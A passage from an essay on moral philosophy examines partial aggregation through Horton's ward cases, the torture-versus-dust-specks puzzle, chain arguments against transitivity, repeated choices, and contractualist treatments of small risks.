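|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Paraplegia | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss of a limb | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss of a finger | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose we first weigh the death against the lost limbs. The lost limbs outweigh it by 10 to 8. The lost fingers are then weighed only against paraplegia, to which they are relevant, and they outweigh it by 1,000 to 400. We should therefore switch to West Ward, even though East Ward has gained more patients than West Ward and each of its new patients faces a worse harm. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable theory can have this result.

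Bourguignon and Mossé reach a similar conclusion about a case in which both sides gain the same patients. One person faces death and 1,001 others face a mild illness, which cannot count against a death. We then add ten people with a severe illness to each side. Suppose ten severe illnesses exactly balance one death, and 1,000 mild illnesses exactly balance ten severe ones. We can match the death with the ten severe illnesses on the other side, and the remaining ten severe illnesses with 1,000 of the mild ones. One mild illness is left over, and because of it the dying person gets no help. Anyone who would toss a coin in Kamm's sore throat case should reject deciding on the basis of that one mild illness.

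If we stay with East Ward, we face the other half of Horton's dilemma. Had the four groups been in separate wards, we would have saved five limbs rather than the dying man, and 1,000 fingers rather than 100 people from paraplegia. So we would have chosen each West Ward group over an East Ward group, yet we choose East Ward when the groups are combined. A full aggregationist has neither problem, because she would choose West Ward by 1,000 to 8 before the new patients arrived and by 1,010 to 408 afterwards.

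Hart replies that we should stay with East Ward and accept this consequence, because partial aggregationists cannot avoid it. We could equally have compared the dying man with the fingers and the paraplegia with the lost limbs, and then both groups in East Ward would have won. Whichever ward we choose for the combined groups, one way of splitting them up favors the other ward. Switching to West Ward would therefore add the absurd reversal without removing the conflict.

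He also has a rule that favors East Ward. Match by Closeness, as he calls it, matches each claim where possible with the relevant claims nearest to it in strength. Lost limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death, so the rule matches all five lost limbs with the 100 cases of paraplegia. That leaves only lost fingers to match with the dying man's claim, and they cannot count against it. Hart defends the rule on the ground that we can give a patient we don't save a better explanation for her paraplegia if we were preventing similar injuries than if we were saving fingers.

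Horton tries to show that this has the absurd result that our duties depend on how far we can reach. He imagines a rescuer with one pair of buttons for choosing between the dying man and the five limbs, and another for choosing between the paraplegia and the fingers. If her arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, she makes two choices and saves the limbs and the fingers. With slightly longer arms, she could make both choices at once, and she would be permitted to save the dying man and prevent the paraplegia instead. Hart answers that she has two separate decisions whatever her reach, because she can combine the buttons however she likes. In the merged wards, by contrast, she cannot save the limbs without leaving 100 people to become paraplegic.

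This answers the point about arms, but the rescuer with the buttons has four possible combinations, and the rankings of three of them form a circle. Saving the limbs and preventing the paraplegia is better than saving the dying man and preventing the paraplegia, because five limbs outweigh a death. Saving the limbs and the fingers is better still, because 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. Yet in the case of the merged wards, Hart judges that saving the dying man and preventing the paraplegia is better than saving the limbs and the fingers. Hart can avoid the circle by treating the two choices separately, but then the dying man is saved only if a wire links the buttons.

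Hart has shown that partial aggregationists can reject the absurd switch to West Ward. His case for accepting the other result is less secure, because it depends on the idea that closer matches give people better explanations. If five limbs justify letting a man die when the buttons are separate, the man can ask why they would not justify it when the buttons are linked. Hart would answer that the limbs then compete with a closer match, the paraplegia. Anyone who counts missed football against other missed football, but not against Jones's pain, already accepts that the force of a claim depends on what it competes with. In Jones's case, though, this protects the person with the most at stake, whereas the man with the separate buttons dies because the paraplegia no longer offsets the limbs.

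## Does the same reasoning settle torture versus dust specks, repeated choices and small risks?

A puzzle from outside academic philosophy takes both sides of Scanlon's case to extremes. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) asked whether you would prefer that one person be horribly tortured for fifty years or that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye. The speck irritates each of them for a fraction of a second before they blink it away, and you are not one of the people affected.

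The arrows are a notation for repeated exponentiation. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 raised to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below it, with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. Even a tower of four 3s equals a number with more than 3.6 trillion digits.

One reader of the post suggested a way to estimate how many specks would equal the torture. If people have ten perceptions a second, and a moment of torture is about half a million times as unpleasant as a speck, then fifty years of torture equals roughly eight quadrillion specks. These figures are guesses, but even a trillion times that answer would be far below 3^^^3.

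### How the puzzle differs from Jones's case

Scanlon's viewers miss a pleasure, whereas a dust speck causes a slight pain. The claim that harms matter more than benefits therefore can't explain a preference for the specks over torture.

The difference in numbers matters more. Parfit could justify rescuing Jones by giving extra weight to people who are badly off, since no real audience is large enough to outweigh his suffering. That justification fails for 3^^^3 people, because if a speck counts for something and the extra weight is finite, the specks are worse than the torture. Anyone who disagrees must either give the worst-off person absolute priority or put some limit on adding up harms.

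Jones is also the victim of an accident, while somebody would have to inflict the torture. Many people think torture is wrong whatever good comes of it, and they can refuse to torture without taking a view on whether small harms add up. The philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) makes this point in *Comparing Harms* about killing one person to relieve a vast number of headaches. Someone may agree that the death would be a better outcome than the headaches but still think we may not kill to relieve them.

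Scanlon asked what we ought to do for Jones, whereas Yudkowsky asked which outcome you would prefer. A contractualist could say that the specks are worse overall but that we still owe it to the one person to prevent the torture. Most of Yudkowsky's readers chose the specks, and he later argued that they were mistaken, using a type of argument Norcross had already developed.

### The chain argument

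Norcross argues that although a mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, billions of headaches are surely worse than one sprain. Enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and the same step can be repeated through more serious injuries up to death. In a shorter version, a million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs. Norcross assumes that "worse than" is transitive (whenever A is worse than B and B worse than C, A must also be worse than C), so ten billion headaches are worse than one death.

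We can build a chain like this from steps that a partial aggregationist accepts. Suppose again that a harm counts against a greater one if it is at least a quarter as large. We start with one person who suffers a harm of 1,024 units. At each step there are five times as many people, and each suffers a quarter as much.

| People | Harm to each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
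| 25 | 64 | 1,600 |
| 125 | 16 | 2,000 |
| 625 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 3,125 | 1 | 3,125 |

When choosing between any two neighboring rows, the partial aggregationist prevents the harms in the lower one. But she helps the one person when choosing between the top and bottom rows, because a harm of 1 is far too small to count against a harm of 1,024. On the estimate above, 27 such steps would be enough to get from fifty years of torture to a dust speck, and the last group would contain about 7.5 quintillion people.

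Yudkowsky's own chain has much smaller steps. He assumes you would choose fifty years of torture for one person over torture lasting one second less for each of a googol people (1 followed by a hundred zeros). If we make a similar trade for every second of the fifty years, the number of people ends up with about 158 billion digits. That is still smaller than a tower of four 3s, which leaves plenty of people for further steps to milder pain. Yudkowsky compares someone who accepts every trade but still prefers the specks to a driver who keeps driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose.

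To choose the specks without giving up transitivity, we would have to reject one of the steps and hold that a single case of some harm is worse than any number of cases of the next harm down. Norcross thinks death is the most likely candidate, but he doubts that anyone seriously believes one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Such a break is even harder to find in Yudkowsky's chain, where each harm differs from the next by only a second of torture. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, agrees with the utilitarians about this case.

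### Does "worse than" have to be transitive?

The American philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the steps but doubts that "better than" is transitive. Like a partial aggregationist, he thinks many lesser harms can outweigh a more severe one only when the two kinds of harm are fairly close in severity. How good an outcome is may therefore depend on what we compare it with.

Temkin also describes a chain of very long lives. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture, life B contains four years of slightly milder pain, and in each later life the pain is a little milder but lasts twice as long. Each life seems worse than the one before. In life Y, the pain is only that of a mild hangnail but lasts more than 32 million years. Many people still think Y is better than A.

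Norcross distrusts this last judgment. Two years out of 32 million is equivalent to 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years, and none of us can imagine having a hangnail for millions of years. He also asks what could make A worse than Y. If A has some feature that explains this and Y lacks it, there must be a point in the chain where one life has the feature and the next does not. The feature should then make the earlier of those two lives worse, but Temkin says that the later one is worse. This objection is strong if the explanation has to be a feature that a life has on its own. Temkin can reply that what matters is how two lives compare, but he would then have to explain why the comparison changes along the chain.

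If transitivity fails, we may also have no acceptable option. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who can kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Then whatever the driver does, he could have done something better.

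Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, tries to keep the judgments about what we should do without giving up transitivity. Suppose we can save one young person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion people from a very slight one. When only two of these options are available, we might think we should save the 10,000 rather than the one, the billions rather than the 10,000, and the one rather than the billions. These judgments form a circle, but they concern what we ought to choose rather than which outcome is better.

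Kamm's idea that we insult a dying person by weighing trivial complaints against his life explains how judgments about what we ought to choose can differ from judgments about which outcome is better. We may owe it to him to save him even if the billions of slight impairments are a worse outcome than his death. "Ought to be chosen over" can therefore go in a circle even though "worse than" does not. Voorhoeve's theory also doesn't leave us stuck like the trolley driver, because if all three options are available, the slight impairments are irrelevant and we should save the 10,000.

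Voorhoeve thinks a consequentialist could avoid the circle too, by counting the relevance of people's claims as part of the outcome. Curing the billions while someone else is dying would then be a different outcome from curing them when nobody is. Temkin objects that we could no longer rank two options without knowing what else we could do. Voorhoeve grants that this is less convenient, but he says the real purpose of transitivity is to ensure that at least one option is not worse than any other.

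Kamm's answer suits Scanlon better than it suits someone who prefers the specks. Suppose chance, rather than anyone's choice, will bring about either the torture or the specks. No rescuer could then show the victim disrespect. Someone who accepts the chain argument about outcomes, but uses Kamm's explanation to justify her choices, would have to hope for the torture. If she finds that unacceptable, she must reject a step in the chain or agree with Temkin.

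*Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* defends the former course, arguing that we have strong independent reasons to reject the combination of judgments Temkin relies on. It is also unclear how common that combination is. Voorhoeve cites a 2010 study by Cowell and colleagues in which only a minority of respondents let lesser harms add up in some cases but not in others.

### What if we make the choice again and again?

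Parfit gave another argument, which doesn't depend on transitivity, in his 2003 reply to Scanlon. He considered the claim that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of 1,051,201 people, we might face this choice once for each person. If we always help the one, everybody gains a year. If we always help the others, everybody gains two years, because each person gains a minute on each of the 1,051,200 occasions when it is someone else's turn, and a year contains 525,600 minutes.

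The same arithmetic applies to other benefits. Suppose one person would gain *B* and each of *n* others would gain *b*. If everyone has one turn as the single person, each ends up with *B* under a policy of helping the one and *n* × *b* under a policy of helping the many. Helping the many is better for everyone exactly when a utilitarian would help the many in the single case.

But it doesn't follow that helping the one person is wrong when we face the choice only once. Fifty doses of a painkiller in fifty minutes could kill a patient who would be fine after one. A critic can answer that the danger of each dose depends on the others, whereas an extra minute of life is worth the same to you however many times we make Parfit's choice. That is a good reply about the size of the benefits, but people's objections can still change with the number of choices. In the full series, each person who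 gives up a year on her own turn gets two years back on other people's turns, so nobody has reason to complain. If the choice arises only once, one person gives up a year and gets at most a minute in return. Pairwise comparison can therefore favor giving the minutes when we choose a policy for the whole series and giving the year when we make a single choice.

This defense is harder to accept if a million doctors each make one of the choices without knowing about the others. Each doctor does the right thing by the pairwise standard, but together they leave everyone a year worse off than they could have been. An anti-aggregationist could say that the doctors should agree on a policy as soon as they discover what is happening, but she would still have to accept that each acted rightly until then.

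Repetition is a much weaker objection to rescuing Jones. For a hundred million viewers to be in the position of Parfit's community, each would have to take a turn in the transmitter room. Each would then miss a quarter of an hour of football almost a hundred million times, which would take more than 2,800 years. In practice, a rule of immediate rescue would interrupt a few matches at most for any one viewer. Still, someone with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of ending up in Jones's place might prefer to take that risk and see the whole match.

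### A tiny risk for each person, or a death for someone?

People often accept small risks of death for the sake of minor benefits. Norcross notes that a national US speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. In a later article, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he turns this attitude into a two-step argument. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, since we would expect about five of them to die. But it is better for them each to face that risk than for them each to have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours. By transitivity, one death is better than five million such headaches.

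Both premises are attractive, but they depend on different ways of looking at the risk. We think about how many people in the group will die when we make the comparison with one death, but about what a one-in-a-million risk means for each person when we make the comparison with the headaches. Contractualists disagree about which is the right way to assess people's claims. On the ex ante approach, we consider each person's prospects before we act, so millions of people have trivial claims. On the ex post approach, we consider how people will end up, so someone may have a claim against death.

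Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, examines the disagreement with a series of cases, most of them from Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the United States, and the government can stop it in one of two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, loses a leg. In the second, each of forty million Californians is exposed to a one-in-forty-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths under the second option is always one, but the cases differ in how the risk works.

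| Case | What determines who dies | Chance that someone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | A genetic predisposition that one Californian already has | 100% |
| Wheel | A random roulette wheel that kills exactly one person | 100% |
| Guns | A separate random device for each person | 63% |
| Gas | One random reaction that kills everyone or no one | 1 in 40 million |

In Dust, it seems clear that Bob should lose his leg, since the alternative is certain to kill someone. But if each Californian has only a claim against a tiny risk, Bob's claim is much stronger than any of theirs. We could add the forty million claims together, but then it is hard to see why it would be wrong to add up the viewers' claims against Jones. Otsuka points out an important difference between the cases, which is that one Californian will actually die, whereas no viewer suffers the disappointment of the whole audience.

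Steuwer devised Gas to show the limits of that answer. In Gas, almost certainly nobody will die, and even the person who ends up worst off can complain only of a one-in-forty-million chance of death. To treat Gas like the other cases because the expected number of deaths is the same, we have to add up tiny claims. Steuwer argues that missing part of a match must be able to count against such a risk, because we should let a million people see the match rather than spare one person a one-in-forty-million chance of death. This is a reply to the objection that even a tiny risk of death is different in kind from missing part of a match.

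He himself thinks we should consider the objective chances that particular people face. In Dust, the Californian with the predisposition is already doomed if we release the hazard there, even though nobody knows who she is. Her claim against certain death outweighs Bob's claim to his leg. In Wheel, nobody is doomed before the wheel spins. Everyone has only a trivial claim, so the government may spare Bob's leg. The same goes for Guns and Gas.

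The philosopher Johann Frick would also discount the claims in Dust if the government couldn't reasonably identify the victim. Steuwer objects that contractualists care whether we could justify an act to a person, even if we don't know her name. He thinks Wheel is different because there is not yet any particular person to whom the government could justify her death.

Steuwer's view lets us refuse to add trivial claims in both the transmitter room and Gas. The drawback is that he treats Dust and Wheel differently, although exactly one Californian dies in each. Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg in Wheel too. The victim's family might well ask why it matters that a wheel rather than a gene selected her.

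### Can a series of small risks undo partial aggregation?

Risks like these are common in everyday life. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives the examples of planting trees beside highways because they look nice and driving to a store to buy popcorn. Each decision is very unlikely to kill anyone, but if enough people make such decisions, some deaths are almost certain. Critics including Barbara Fried argue that limits on aggregation lead to bad results once we take risk into account.

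Lazar thinks a partial aggregationist can answer these critics, and sets out the conditions a successful principle would have to meet. It should let risks of comparable harms add up, so that we may spare more than five million people a one-in-ten-million risk of death rather than one person a one-in-two risk. No number of headaches should outweigh a high enough risk that a particular person will die, but enough headaches should outweigh a very low one. The principle should also sometimes allow us to begin a long series of low-risk choices, even if somebody will very probably die along the way. A partial aggregationist who accepts this last condition has to allow a series of choices that leads to someone's death for the sake of many trivial benefits, provided that each choice adds only a little risk.

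Suppose that a television station could interrupt every match for fifteen minutes to check its equipment, and that each check would remove a one-in-ten-million chance of an engineer suffering as Jones did. Most of us would skip the check. Over ten million matches without checks, we would expect one such accident. So we would interrupt one match to spare Jones, but accept that someone will probably suffer just as much so that many matches can be shown without interruption.

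Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that two similar attitudes are inconsistent. It seems wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save someone else's life, but acceptable to expose a person to a tiny risk of death to cure her headache. Yet if we cure five million people's headaches with a pill that carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, the chance that at least one of them will die is greater than 99 percent.

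Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue against every form of partial aggregation. An argument of this kind starts with one patient, for whom preventing a migraine is worth more than removing a tiny risk of death. If we should prevent her migraine, we should do the same for each of millions of others. Together, these choices prevent millions of migraines and leave someone to die, a trade that partial aggregationists reject. Horton concludes that we should accept full aggregation.

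Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that risk is not the source of the problem, because exactly similar arguments work without it. These arguments depend on principles about series of choices, such as the idea that a series must be acceptable if every choice in it is. Wu thinks such principles conflict with our intuitions about other cases, including ones where two options are on a par. Suppose you can't rank a career in law against one in music, and a small raise in either wouldn't change that. You could reasonably leave a law job with the raise for a music job, and later leave the music job for the same law job without the raise. Each change is reasonable, but together they leave you in the job you started with, at lower pay.

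Circular preferences can cause the same trouble. The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who gets $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current by an amount too small to feel. He accepts every offer, and after a thousand increases he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Norcross doubts that every increase could leave the man just as comfortable as before, but people can have preferences like his even if Norcross is right.

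These examples show that we can't always judge a series of choices by looking at each one separately, but they don't settle what a partial aggregationist should do when she can see the whole series in advance. A health service that expects to treat five million headaches with a pill knows that someone will probably die from it. If the service judges the program by its likely results, it must stop giving the pill, even though every patient would be sensible to take it, but it can continue if it considers each patient's prospects, as Steuwer recommends. On the same approach, the television station may skip its equipment checks as long as nothing has already determined that a particular engineer will be hurt, but it must interrupt the match once Jones is trapped.
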